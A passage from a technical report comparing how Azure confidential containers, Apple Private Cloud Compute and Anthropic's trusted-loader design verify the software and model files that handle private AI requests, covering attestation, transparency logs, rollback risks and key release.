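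The evidence is the same in all of these cases. A verifier that has read the policy can tell that any radiology container came from the hospital and had a version number of 3 or higher, but not whether that number was 3 or 7. Without runtime registers, the agent has no obvious place in the evidence to record which fragments it has loaded. Software in the VM can fill only one field while it runs, the 64-byte report data, and in this design that field usually holds the hash of an encryption key.

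The result changes if the rule's `includes` also contains `fragments`. Fragment 7 could then add a rule for the same issuer and feed with a minimum of 1. In version 0.3.0 of the enforcement code, a fragment needs to satisfy only one of the rules in force, so fragment 2 would load, and the policy's hash would not change. This could easily happen by accident, because the manual's tool builds a policy and a fragment from the same configuration file, and its sample fragment contains such a rule with a minimum of 1. A verifier that relies on the minimum should reject policies whose rule lists `fragments` in `includes`, or trust the signer never to lower the minimum.

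### What raising the minimum costs

Suppose the hospital finds the "no fracture" fault in versions 3 to 6 and fixes it in version 7. It raises the minimum version in the rule from `3` to `7`. This changes the policy's hash, and the hash in a running VM's evidence cannot change, so the hospital has to start new VMs with the new policy. Restarting is also the only way to clear a faulty fragment that has already loaded. The manual's sample policy covers 17 kinds of action, including loading a fragment but not unloading one.

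The hospital also has to put the new hash into every key release policy. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release Policy (SKR) Examples for Confidential Computing (ACC)* shows rules for VMs that compare each item of evidence with a fixed value, so the new VMs will fail any such rule that names the old hash. As with pinned lists, someone then has to delete the old hash. Otherwise, the cloud company can start a VM with the old policy, load version 3 and still receive the keys.

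If the hospital keeps the rules for all 40 departments in one policy, raising the minimum for radiology changes the hash for every department. With five such fixes a year and three key release policies, the hospital would add 15 hashes and delete 15 others. That is far less work than pinning, which could need up to 480 new lists a year. The other 475 or so releases would require no change. One policy per department would limit each restart to one department, but the hospital would have 40 hashes to maintain.

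If owners could keep the minimum version at the key service, they could raise it with one edit. But the evidence would not show a later edit that lowered it, as is also the case with the image policy at Trustee. I think the restarts are worth it for a hospital that wants to prove which versions it excluded in June.

### Compared with a plain list of approved keys

Unlike a plain list of approved keys, an Azure fragment rule limits each signer to a named series of fragments and particular kinds of permission, and it sets a minimum version. The signed fragment also fixes how a container runs, including its command and mounted folders, whereas a cosign signature on an image covers only the image's contents and repository name.

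These limits work best against the cloud company, which holds old fragments with genuine signatures but cannot alter their feeds or version numbers. They protect much less against someone who has stolen the hospital's signing key, since the thief can write radiology's feed into a malicious fragment and give it version number 1,000. Separate issuers and keys for each department would at least confine a thief to the department whose key they stole.

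The approved signers may also include one that the customer did not choose, because Microsoft's policy generator adds default fragment rules for the containers that mount Azure file storage, secrets and code repositories. The customer can set a minimum version for this infrastructure fragment or leave out the default fragments with `--exclude-default-fragments`. A hospital that uses confidential containers to keep its cloud company away from patient data should probably leave them out if it can manage without those features, since they let the cloud company's own containers into the VM.

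*SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, raises a more basic objection. The customer can verify the policy, but the program that enforces it is part of a VM image that Microsoft supplies and the customer cannot replace. The survey describes that image as closed source and concludes that customers must still trust Azure. In Johnson and colleagues' design, the processor measures the image, so a verifier can notice when it changes, and Microsoft publishes the agent's source code. But unless outsiders can rebuild the image from source and get the same measurement, only Microsoft can vouch for what the measured software does, including whether it enforces the policy's minimum version.

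### Microsoft's ledger of approved releases

Microsoft also runs AI models as a service on confidential VMs with GPUs. Thousands of customers cannot each approve a new policy hash before an urgent security fix goes out. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, a September 2024 article that describes plans as well as working parts, instead lets Microsoft change the service at any time, as long as it first records the new release in a transparency log, which it calls a ledger. The entries contain container hashes and policies, and pointers to source code and build records where these exist. Microsoft signs each claim, so auditors can trace a false one to whoever made it.

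The ledger issues receipts, which serve as inclusion proofs. When an inference VM starts, its virtual TPM records hashes of the system disk and the container policy. The VM obtains a token from Microsoft's attestation service confirming these measurements, then presents the token to Microsoft's key service, along with receipts for the VM image and the container policy. The key service compares the token with its key release policy. If everything matches, it sends the VM the private key that decrypts customers' prompts, encrypted so that only that VM can read it.

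The client requests the current public key from the key service and never checks the VM that answers its prompt. The key service returns the key with hardware attestation that the service generated and manages the key, and a receipt that ties the key to the current key release policy. If both are valid, the client encrypts its prompt with the key. These checks establish that only VMs running a registered image and policy can read the prompt, but not which registered release will do so. This arrangement suits a large service because load balancers can send the encrypted prompt to any VM that holds the key.

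As with any log rule, registration alone does not prevent a rollback. The key release policy protects against one by including the container policy hash expected for the deployment. Microsoft's administrators can change the key release policy, but the ledger also records every change, so an auditor could see an old hash return. The article mentions no minimum version.

An outside auditor who reads the ledger may still find only a hash, because some OpenAI models use proprietary inference code. In those cases, Microsoft says it may rely on limits on what the code can access, such as restricted network and disk access, to show that the code cannot leak prompts.

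### Whether the ledger covers model files

The article says that Microsoft records every artifact that governs or has access to prompts and completions. It names the VM image, the container hashes and the policies, but does not mention model weights separately. As with signed images, the container's hash covers weights packed in the image, but if a container downloads the weights, the ledger may identify only the downloading program. This may not matter much for privacy as long as the limits around the containers hold, but a customer could not tell from the receipts which model wrote a given answer.

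Johnson and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Triton inference server with the model weights stored outside the container images. After attestation, one container fetched a decryption key and mounted an encrypted remote disk holding the model, which the Triton container then read. SEV-SNP reduced throughput by 26%, and the policy checks reduced it by a further 1%. The policy fixed the layers of both containers but not the contents of the model, so anyone with the encryption key could supply a different model without changing the policy's hash.

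That disk used dm-integrity, a Linux feature that attaches an authentication tag to each block. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that someone can replay old blocks with their old tags, because the tags do not show which version is the latest. If the hospital stored its adapters this way and reused one key all year, the cloud company could copy the encrypted disk in March and put the copy back in December. The tags would still be valid, and a minimum version for the containers would not help, because the agent checks no version number for the adapter. The hospital could prevent this by using a new key for each release and withdrawing the old one, or by putting the adapter in an image layer that a fragment lists.

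### Present status

Microsoft's confidential inference service is still a preview. It began in 2024 with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, and Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* invited customers to sign up for access. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), a slide deck by Azure's chief technology officer, still marks the Whisper service as "Preview" but lists Azure's confidential ledger and attestation service as generally available. Microsoft's product overview also describes confidential inference in terms of Whisper. A hospital that wanted to serve its own adapters would more likely build its own service on Azure's confidential GPU VMs, which the 2024 article already described as possible. It would then have to write its own rule for accepting model files.

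## Apple Private Cloud Compute: accepting any release recorded in a public log

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles tasks for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, that need a larger model than the user's phone, tablet or computer can run. Before an iPhone encrypts a request, it compares each PCC machine's software with Apple's public log itself, and it accepts any machine that matches an entry. Clients of Microsoft's inference service instead rely on a key service to compare each machine with a ledger of releases.

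Apple devices send a lot of private text to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the client software on a Mac and an iPhone in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and found that even summarising an email uses PCC. Users have no setting that limits Apple Intelligence to the local model.

### From a signed release to an encrypted request

A PCC release consists of an operating system image, which Apple derived from iOS and macOS, and a set of cryptexes. A cryptex is a signed disk image that the operating system attaches to its file system, so Apple can ship a program separately from the system. Macs use them too. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) reproduces the log of a Mac that checked and attached 23 cryptexes in succession, mostly for Apple Intelligence. On PCC's servers, which Apple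 calls nodes, cryptexes deliver the applications, according to chapter summaries of Apple's PCC Security Guide captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement, describes most of the path from a release to a request:

1. Apple signs a release and enters its measurements in a transparency log.
2. A node starts, and Secure Boot lets it run only software that Apple has signed. An early program called darwin-init downloads and installs the cryptexes before the node begins normal work, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*.
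3. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, loads the trust cache, a list of all the code that may run. Apple signs this list for that particular node, and nothing can add to it while the node is running.
4. The node produces an attestation with its measurements and a public key. The private key cannot leave the Secure Enclave.
5. The iPhone asks a load balancer for nodes and receives a small subset of them. It checks each node's hardware certificate and looks for a release in the log that matches the attested measurements.
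6. The iPhone encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key to the public keys of the nodes that passed. The load balancer cannot read it.

Apple approves software separately for each node, but the log has one entry for a release that many nodes run. An appendix to the Security Guide covers "canonicalization", the construction of a release from a signed boot ticket. This step presumably removes the parts of the ticket that differ between nodes, since otherwise each node would need its own entry.

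When a request needs several nodes, the first ones validate the others' attestations for the iPhone, which doesn't check every node itself. The iPhone can rely on this as long as the first nodes' measured software applies the same rule that the iPhone would.

### Programs are in the log, but model files may not be

Apple's promises about the log concern code. Apple publishes measurements of all code running on PCC and says the attestation includes all code on the node. The images it releases to researchers include the operating system, applications and "all relevant executables". Model weights are data that a program reads, so none of these promises clearly covers them.

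Apple says separately that all code and "model assets" have the same integrity protection as the Signed System Volume. On a Mac, this protection seals the system's files under a signed tree of hashes, much like the dm-verity checks on container layers. An intruder could not alter a sealed model file undetected, but the seal doesn't establish that the attestation includes the tree's root hash or that the log has an entry for it.

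| Part of a node | What Apple or its guide's summaries state | What remains open for model files |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and programs | Signed, measured and in the log | |
| Cryptexes | Distribute the applications | Whether weights or adapters also come this way |
| Model assets | Same integrity protection as the system volume | Whether the attestation contains their hashes |
| Cloud-distributed assets | Help manage a node's behaviour between restarts | Whether these include weights or adapters |
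| Runtime configuration | Some programs accept new settings while running | Whether a setting can select a different model or adapter |

The last two rows come from a chapter of the guide called "Runtime Configuration and Assets". Loading assets at runtime is compatible with Apple's requirement that nobody can enlarge privileged access at runtime "such as by loading additional software" if the assets contain no programs, and the trust cache would block any new program anyway. But a setting can still change what an approved program does. Cyber Security News reports a flaw, since fixed, in which files on a node's writable disk could influence its programs without appearing in the attestation. The researcher who found it worked only in Apple's research environment.

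Apple's announcements therefore do not establish how base weights and adapters reach a node, whether an iPhone's check covers them, or whether a node can swap an adapter without restarting. Anyone relying on PCC as a precedent for hot swaps would need to check these points in that chapter of the guide and in the chapters on software layering, stateless inference and release transparency.

The answers would determine which acceptance rule PCC applies to models. If adapters are in the cryptexes of a logged release, each new adapter produces a new log entry, and the iPhone accepts the adapter along with the programs. If adapters are separately signed assets, PCC accepts programs because they are in the log but accepts models because Apple signed them. Apple could then load any adapter it had ever signed without changing the log or the attestation.

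The iPhone's request names a model, but a name, unlike a hash, does not identify the exact model files. Outsiders have therefore had to study the model through its answers. Dittmar and colleagues found a way to send their own prompts to PCC and concluded that it used the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. An attested model hash would have shown directly whether the model had changed.

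### A release aimed at one person

If a government forced Apple to read one journalist's requests on an ordinary cloud service, Apple could alter the software on one server and direct the journalist's traffic there. With PCC, Apple would have to enter the altered release in the public log, because iPhones will not encrypt requests to a node whose software has no entry. Anyone could see the entry, and Apple could not quietly delete it afterwards.

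Like any transparency log, Apple's approach depends on everyone seeing the same entries. Apple gives researchers a tool for checking the log's consistency, but its announcements do not mention outside witnesses. Some other systems run the log inside a TEE, where trusted code tracks the latest state so the operator cannot rewind it, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes.

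Apple also tries to stop anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a particular node, a defence it calls target diffusion. A relay run by an outside company hides the sender's network address. Each request carries a credential based on blind signatures, meaning the issuer signed it without seeing it and cannot later tell whose it was. The load balancer picks nodes without receiving any information about who sent the request.

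Suppose PCC has 1,000 nodes, an attacker controls one, and each iPhone encrypts its requests to 10 nodes picked at random. The attacker's node can then decrypt about 1% of all requests. If the journalist sends 20 requests a day, there is an 18% chance that the node can decrypt at least one of them on a given day, and over a month this is almost certain. So target diffusion doesn't keep the journalist's text away from a compromised node forever. But the attacker gets the text mixed in with other people's and without a name, unless the text itself reveals the name, as an email often would.

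An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could offer the compromised node to every iPhone. The node would then appear in 100% of the subsets instead of 1%, and Apple says outsiders can audit the selection statistically. Real load balancers favour nodes that are ready for work, so a smaller bias would be harder to notice.

Dittmar and colleagues found that the credentials worked less neatly than Apple's documents describe. A device holds a long-lived token and a batch of one-time tokens for individual requests. Each one-time token contains a number computed from the long-lived token and a random salt:

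nonce = SHA256(long-lived token || salt)

Anyone with all three pieces can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request, so a compromised node could group the requests it receives by device, though it would still lack the owner's name. In tests, PCC also accepted a one-time token between two and five times, accepted tokens copied from another Mac, and processed requests in which the signature on the long-lived token had been overwritten. These lapses weaken Apple's control over who may use the service more than they weaken anyone's privacy. Apple's published source code does check that signature, so reading the source was not enough to know what the running service did.

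### The first 90 days

Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The second condition suggests that Apple wants to avoid revealing unreleased features or unpatched flaws, though Apple does not give its reasons.

Say Apple logs a release on 1 March and starts using it the same day. It has until 30 May to publish the software. Until then, users can know that:

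- Apple approved the release, and its measurements are in the log.
- Other people's iPhones accept it under the same rule.
- Apple is now committed to one set of files, since substitutes would have different hashes.

Researchers cannot know what the release does until they have its files. An iPhone accepts the release on 1 March because it is recorded in the public log, and Apple describes no requirement that the phone wait until researchers have the files. If the release copied every prompt, it could do so for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could find the code.

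Apple calls publication an enforceable guarantee because devices send data only to nodes running "publicly listed software". However, the device checks only that a release is listed in the log. If Apple missed the deadline for publishing the files, researchers would notice an entry without them, but the iPhone would presumably keep accepting the release.

Once Apple publishes a release, outsiders can download its files and start it in the Virtual Research Environment, which simulates a PCC node on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. The simulation changes the boot process and the kernel but runs the other programs unmodified. Researchers can debug the simulated node and send it prompts, which "demonstration models" answer. Apple pays up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a node and up to $1,000,000 for the most serious remote attacks on request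 data.

### A logged program that keeps a copy of the photo

Apple Reference Image uses PCC to turn a camera's raw data into a signed photo, so the PCC program has to read that data. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) asked whether the published checks would stop such a program from learning from the data, and built a small demonstration of what a log entry doesn't prove.

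In one experiment, researchers wrote two programs that resize a photo and return it. The second also fed a 64 by 64 pixel version to a small neural network and kept part of the network's gradient, the numbers a training step uses to adjust the weights. The researchers entered both programs in a simulated log. For all 27 test photos, both passed the client's checks and returned identical files.

The gradient was enough to rebuild the small photo almost perfectly, with no colour value off by more than 6 × 10⁻⁸. This works because of how a network's first layer is built. If the layer computes z = Wx + b from an input x, then for any row i of the weights:

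∂L/∂W_i = (∂L/∂z_i) · x  and  ∂L/∂b_i = ∂L/∂z_i

Here L is the training error. If the second quantity isn't zero, dividing the first by it gives x, the photo. The program kept about 48 KB per photo, which is the size of a 64 by 64 image with three colours (12,288 values) stored at four bytes per value.

The result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the client accepted anything in the log and Husain and Nguyen put both programs there. They do not claim that Apple trains on these photos. Their servers were ordinary containers, with a software key in place of the hardware. Real PCC nodes have defences that the demonstration left out. A node's data volume gets new random encryption keys at each reboot, so a stored gradient would be lost when the node restarted. Only logs and metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave the node.

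Those defences are part of the release's software, so a release that kept gradients could also add a way to send them out. The two programs had different measurements, and someone who read the second one would find the extra step. The log supplies the exact files to read, but users' protection still depends on researchers reading them, which may not happen until months after a release. Husain and Nguyen add that the log also does not prove how a model, a runtime setting or an asset without code behaves.

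### How an old release stops running

A faulty release stays in the log after Apple replaces it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw in the writable-disk case, lists release 5E290.3 as the fix. Earlier releases are still in the log, so something other than the log has to keep nodes from starting them.

On iPhones, the boot signature does this. When a phone installs an operating system, it sends Apple the hashes of the software, the identity of its chip and a fresh random number. Apple signs them together only if it still allows that version. The random number prevents anyone from reusing a saved signature later, and the chip identity prevents its use on another phone.

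PCC seems to work similarly. Apple approves each trust cache for one specific node, and Cyber Security News reports that darwin-init "personalizes" cryptexes, the usual word for tying an Apple signature to one device. Apple can therefore retire a release by refusing to sign it for any more nodes. If an intruder copied an old disk image to another node, it would not start. Nodes already running the old release would still need a restart, and Apple does not say in its announcements whether an approval lasts for one boot or longer.

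This stops an intruder but not Apple, which operates the nodes and signs the releases. In the hospital example, the cloud company could reload the March radiology adapter but could not make new signatures. Apple could sign an old release again without adding a log entry, because the old entry is still there. An expiry date on log entries, or a minimum version on the iPhone, would prevent this. The announcements mention neither, though the guide's chapter on release transparency may. Users can review transparency data on their own devices, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, so a user who looked might at least notice an old release afterwards.

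### Apple's software in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that part of the service would run on Google Cloud. Apple and Google had jointly built new models using the technology behind Gemini, and the most demanding tasks needed NVIDIA GPUs. The Google Cloud machines combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan chip, which Google Cloud (2026) describes as a hardware root of trust. A root of trust is the component whose signature a verifier accepts without further proof.

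Apple strengthened the evidence used in ordinary confidential computing in two ways. First, any component that could leak user data if compromised needs an attestation backed by at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who stole Intel's attestation keys could imitate a TDX machine but would still lack the other vendor's signature. Second, an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. An Intel signature shows that a genuine chip produced the evidence but not where the chip is, so someone could buy the same processor, attach probes to its memory and offer it as a PCC node. This attack would fail if Apple's software refuses machines that are not in the ledger.

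InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of verification. That is probably right about forged evidence for the components that Apple's rule covers, but user data could still be exposed, because an attacker who can read a TDX machine's memory doesn't need to forge evidence. Apple accounts for this by attesting the host's software as well as the confidential VM's, so altering the host to spy on the VM would change the evidence. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential VM, away from outside input.

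According to Husain and Nguyen, the new arrangement gives users independent hardware evidence but requires them to trust more companies, with more firmware and longer supply chains.

Apple still controls which software runs, because its devices trust only PCC software that it has cryptographically approved, wherever the machine is. Apple has promised to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. However, Intel machines cannot use the boot chain of Apple's own chips, and the announcement doesn't explain what prevents a rollback on those machines.

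The protections were also incomplete at first. Apple said it would phase them in over a summer preview period but did not list which ones were missing, and it promised to update the Security Guide later in 2026. Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over PCC provisioning for the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before the move to Google was public (Apple, *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls*, 2026).

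Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a scale for cloud AI at a conference later that June. Level 0 relies on company policy. Level 1 adds auditable, isolated machines with a measured boot, and level 2 adds public transparency and protection against targeting. Level 3 adds defences against supply-chain tampering and side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example). Level 3 closely resembles Apple's description of its own service, so the scale is more useful as a list of Apple's priorities than as an independent rating.

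### Apple as operator and root of trust

*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a competing design, objects that outsiders can inspect Apple's binaries but cannot rebuild them from source, and that Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware. The paper grades PCC and other systems on seven properties, using public evidence about Apple's original design. The table gives its grades for the three commercial systems and its own design.

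| Property | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | Anthropic's design | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inference node can read the request | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| No user data outlives the request | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Outsiders can rebuild the software from source | Partial | None | None | Full |
| Traffic does not identify the user | Full | Full | None | Full |
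| Users can check hardware evidence | Full | Full | None | Full |
| The operator does not vouch for its own hardware | None | Full | Full | Full |
| Others can run it on hardware they can buy | None | Partial | Partial | Full |

The grades need careful reading because the developers chose the properties, and only their own system gets full marks on all seven. Their text and table agree on Apple but not on Google or Anthropic. In the text, they criticise Google for being both operator and root of trust, as Apple is, but in the table they give it full marks for separating the two. They credit Anthropic's design with remote attestation in the text but give it no marks for this in the table.

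The first complaint is less serious, because the log already ties the published binary to the running software, so a researcher can study what runs without the source code. Rebuilding the binary from source would mainly save researchers work, since source is much easier to read. Dittmar and colleagues say PCC's binaries lack symbols, the names that programmers give to functions, and Apple has published source code only for certain components. Apple does supply two of the most sensitive parts, the Secure Enclave's firmware and the bootloader, without encryption.

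The second complaint is more fundamental because it concerns the evidence that the log rule depends on. An iPhone trusts a node's measurements because Apple has certified the node. If Apple, or an intruder with access to its certificate system, certified a fake node, that node could report the measurements of a harmless logged release while running something else, and nothing in the log would look unusual. Apple's safeguards are procedural. Several teams cross-check the hardware before it enters service, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. These safeguards make a fake node harder to introduce, but users cannot check them from their phones.

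OpenPcc avoids this by relying on Intel and NVIDIA for hardware evidence. OpenPcc reports that its prototype added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time per request when tested with Llama-3 8B, a small open model. Apple's machines at Google now have a similar advantage, since Apple cannot sign on behalf of Intel, NVIDIA or Google. The grade of "none" fits the nodes built on Apple's own chips better than it fits the newer nodes at Google.

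In both deployments, Apple's operating system on the user's device checks the evidence, so a user who suspected Apple of faking a node would also have to consider whether the device really performed the check. Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2 and found that it used the PCC protocol, including validating a node's attestation before sending a request.

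## Anthropic's loader design: running only programs signed by its build server

With Private Cloud Compute, the user's iPhone decides whether to trust a machine. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a design in June 2025 in which its key server makes that decision. The design applies a signer policy to the code that runs on the AI chips, and Anthropic both signs the code and checks the machines.

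Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) gives two reasons for the work: to protect model weights from theft and to prove to users that their data stays private. Anthropic called the design a sketch and said it was too soon to forecast what features might come of it. A longer companion paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), covers the principles and risks of such systems in general. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.)

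### A small loader that looks like a chip

Large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, chips such as GPUs, and the software that feeds those chips is large and may change often. If all of it were trusted, each change would require a new review and probably a new reference value. Anthropic therefore leaves most of its inference server untrusted and puts a small loader in a separate virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest.

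The loader decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator, starts the computation and encrypts the result. The inference server interacts only with something that behaves like a chip with encrypted inputs and outputs, which Anthropic calls a "virtual accelerator".

The inference server also supplies the programs for this virtual accelerator. Anthropic does not define "program", but it presumably means the compiled instructions for running a model on the chip. The loader accepts a program only if it has been signed by Anthropic's continuous integration server, which builds the company's code. Anthropic says this signature ensures that several engineers have reviewed what runs. Without this check, an intruder on the inference server could send a program that copies the weights into its output. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a similar danger, in which an attacker secretly loads an extra program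 onto an accelerator and uses it to read the accelerator's confidential memory.

### One set of weights and one request

The weights take this path, with the key exchange filled in from the companion paper:

1. Anthropic encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage.
2. The loader's machine starts. Its TPM measures each stage of the boot.
3. The loader connects to the key server through the untrusted host. It sends an attestation that contains a one-time public key.
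4. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the one-time public key and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. It never releases them.

A customer's request then goes through more hands:

1. The customer's software encrypts the prompt before it reaches Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's API server decrypts the prompt, converts it into tokens and encrypts it again.
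3. The inference server passes the encrypted tokens to the loader.
4. The loader decrypts the tokens and runs a signed program on them.
5. The loader encrypts the reply, which returns to the customer through the API server.

| Check | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TPM measurement | The loader's boot stages, code and debug settings | Programs and weights that arrive later |
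| Build server's signature | Each program sent to the accelerator | The weights |
| Key server's decision | Whether this machine may have a key | What the machine does with the key afterwards |

The API server reads the prompt in step 2. Anthropic says this server's security matters as much as the inference server's, but its post doesn't cover it. A customer who could check only the loader would therefore still not know who else had read the prompt.

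The loader's virtual machine was also not a full TEE. In 2025 the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not well established, so Anthropic relied on its cloud companies to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. A cloud administrator who controlled the hypervisor might have been able to read the loader's memory while the TPM kept reporting the expected values. Hardware has since improved, though this helps only on chips that support confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes confidential computing across as many as eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links between them, at up to 98% of normal speed in NVIDIA's own tests.

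### One attested program for many models

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a trusted program that contains nothing specific to any one model. The program's image is not secret, and anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it, so it must not contain the owner's weights, architecture or keys. A generic program can also serve many models and should seldom need to change, so its reference value can stay the same when the owner retrains a model.

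The drawback is that the attestation does not identify the model. Machines running the company's best model, its cheapest model, or older weights can all produce the same measurements.

Anthropic describes the build server signing programs but describes no equivalent for weights. Instead, the loader accepts a weights file if the right key decrypts it. If the encryption also detects tampering, as common methods do, an outsider without the key cannot make a substitute that the loader will accept. But the loader can still decrypt old weights for as long as the key server releases their key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, because a thief who got it could decrypt them all. Using a separate key for each release would also let the company withdraw a release, because no newly started loader could run those weights once the key server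 stopped releasing their key.

A LoRA adapter would probably be loaded the same way. The program has to include the extra multiplication, so the build server would sign a version that supports adapters. Anthropic could then swap adapters of the same shape without another signature or any change in the measurements.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes making the evidence identify the model again by having an open-source server record the hash of the weights it has loaded, for example in an RTMR. An auditor separately certifies a property of the weights with that hash, such as their score on a test of resistance to malicious instructions, so the owner can keep the weights secret.

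### When the signer is also the verifier

The key server is the verifier in Anthropic's design. Anthropic writes that the decision whether an environment is trusted "ultimately rests on the keyserver". Customers have no part in that decision, which is consistent with how *OpenPcc* rated the design on hardware evidence that users can check: "none".

Under a signer policy, Anthropic can find out more about a program than a customer could. If the loader runs a program with a valid signature, Anthropic can look up the source code and the reviewers' names in its own build records. A customer would learn only that Anthropic had signed the program.

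But those records show which programs the build server signed, not which ones ran. The untrusted inference server selects which signed program to send, and Anthropic mentions no minimum version, so an intruder on that server could send an older signed program with a known bug. Anthropic could work out afterwards which program had run only if the loader recorded program hashes, and the post does not describe such a record.

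The key server needs the same care as the loader. In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights, and edits the key policy to give themselves decryption access. The attacker can then decrypt the weights without using the loader. The owner can avoid this by running its own key server, but has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. It can also run the key server inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. According to the paper, RAND's security levels for models whose theft would be dangerous effectively require this.

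Old loaders are a further risk. If Anthropic retires a loader because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the key server's list, an attacker can start the flawed version, obtain the keys and then exploit the flaw. The paper calls this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". It is the same problem as the hospital's undeleted reference value, but here the model's weights are at risk.

### If the build server is compromised, or one company controls it

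If someone has tampered with the build server, its signature no longer proves that engineers reviewed a program, and intruders have broken into other companies' build systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that an attacker could get in through an infected template for the build machines, a developer's compromised workstation, or build tools altered during download. They cite a 2016 security talk that showed some SGX build tools were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection.

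An intruder who got a malicious program signed could run it where the weights and prompts are unencrypted. The loader encrypts all outgoing data, but the program writes the replies and could hide pieces of the weights in those sent to an accomplice's account. Anthropic suggests that future loaders might limit outgoing bandwidth. At 1 megabyte per second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

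Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a build can fail to reassure people even when nobody has broken into it. If the model owner alone builds the trusted program, the cloud company and the users cannot be sure that the owner did not add a way to read their data. This matters little for protecting weights, since Anthropic has no reason to steal its own model, but it is a serious gap for proving privacy to customers, because the party they might want protection from also writes, builds, signs and checks the code.

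The paper offers three ways for the other parties to satisfy themselves that a binary matches source code they have read:

- **Reproducible builds.** Everyone builds the program from the same source and compares the results. Every step has to give identical output, including the compiler, the container image and the final packaging.
- **Binary analysis.** Experts compare the finished binary with the source, using tools such as BinDiff.
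- **A third party's binary.** A separate organisation or open-source project owns the program and publishes it, with evidence from one of the other two methods.

All three could work for the loader. It contains no secrets, so Anthropic could publish its source, and a customer could rebuild it and get the same measurement that the TPM reports. The programs it runs are harder, because a program for running Claude would reveal much of Claude's architecture, which the paper treats as confidential. The customer could see from the loader's source that it runs whatever Anthropic signs, but could not read the signed programs.

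The customer could still learn something from the limits that the loader places on every program, much as Microsoft proposes for proprietary OpenAI code. If all output leaves encrypted, a program cannot simply write prompts to a log. It might still copy one customer's prompt into another customer's reply if it processed both together. Only someone who had read the program, such as an outside auditor sworn to secrecy, could rule that out.

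### What Anthropic has built since 2025

Anthropic has not announced that the loader is in use. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on model weights, including a second employee's approval for access and limits on outgoing data, but no attested loader. Anthropic also says in the report that its protections do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques, the kind of threat a TEE is meant to help with. Parts of the report are redacted, so the list may be incomplete.

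That month the company also considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, shows that in April it chose two other projects. One was a mock research environment under extreme security. The other was meant to tie each output to a specific set of weights, in case sophisticated attackers modified a model after training.

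Anthropic reported in October 2026 that a prototype now checks that replies from its live service come from the right weights, and that it signs all its internal token traffic. The signing has exposed one harmless fault. The company also plans to run inference in isolated environments soon. It has added goals for physical and platform security because it is building its own data centres, where it can't rely on a cloud company to handle them.

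In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Until then, according to an Anthropic post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), users could not check that a reply came from the model the developer named. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then a proof for each reply. This fills the gap left by a model-agnostic loader, without requiring users to trust the server's hardware.

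Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU work as producing it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The test used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a client needs about 17 seconds to check it on 24 processor threads.

With that much extra computation, a provider could prove only a sample of its replies. If customers picked one reply in 1,000 after receiving it, the proofs would add about 7% to the GPU work. A provider that secretly sent 1% of 100,000 requests to a cheaper model would then face 100 checks and a 63% chance of failing at least one. The customer still has to know which commitment is correct, and the proof does not show that the prompt stayed private.

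### Key servers run by someone else

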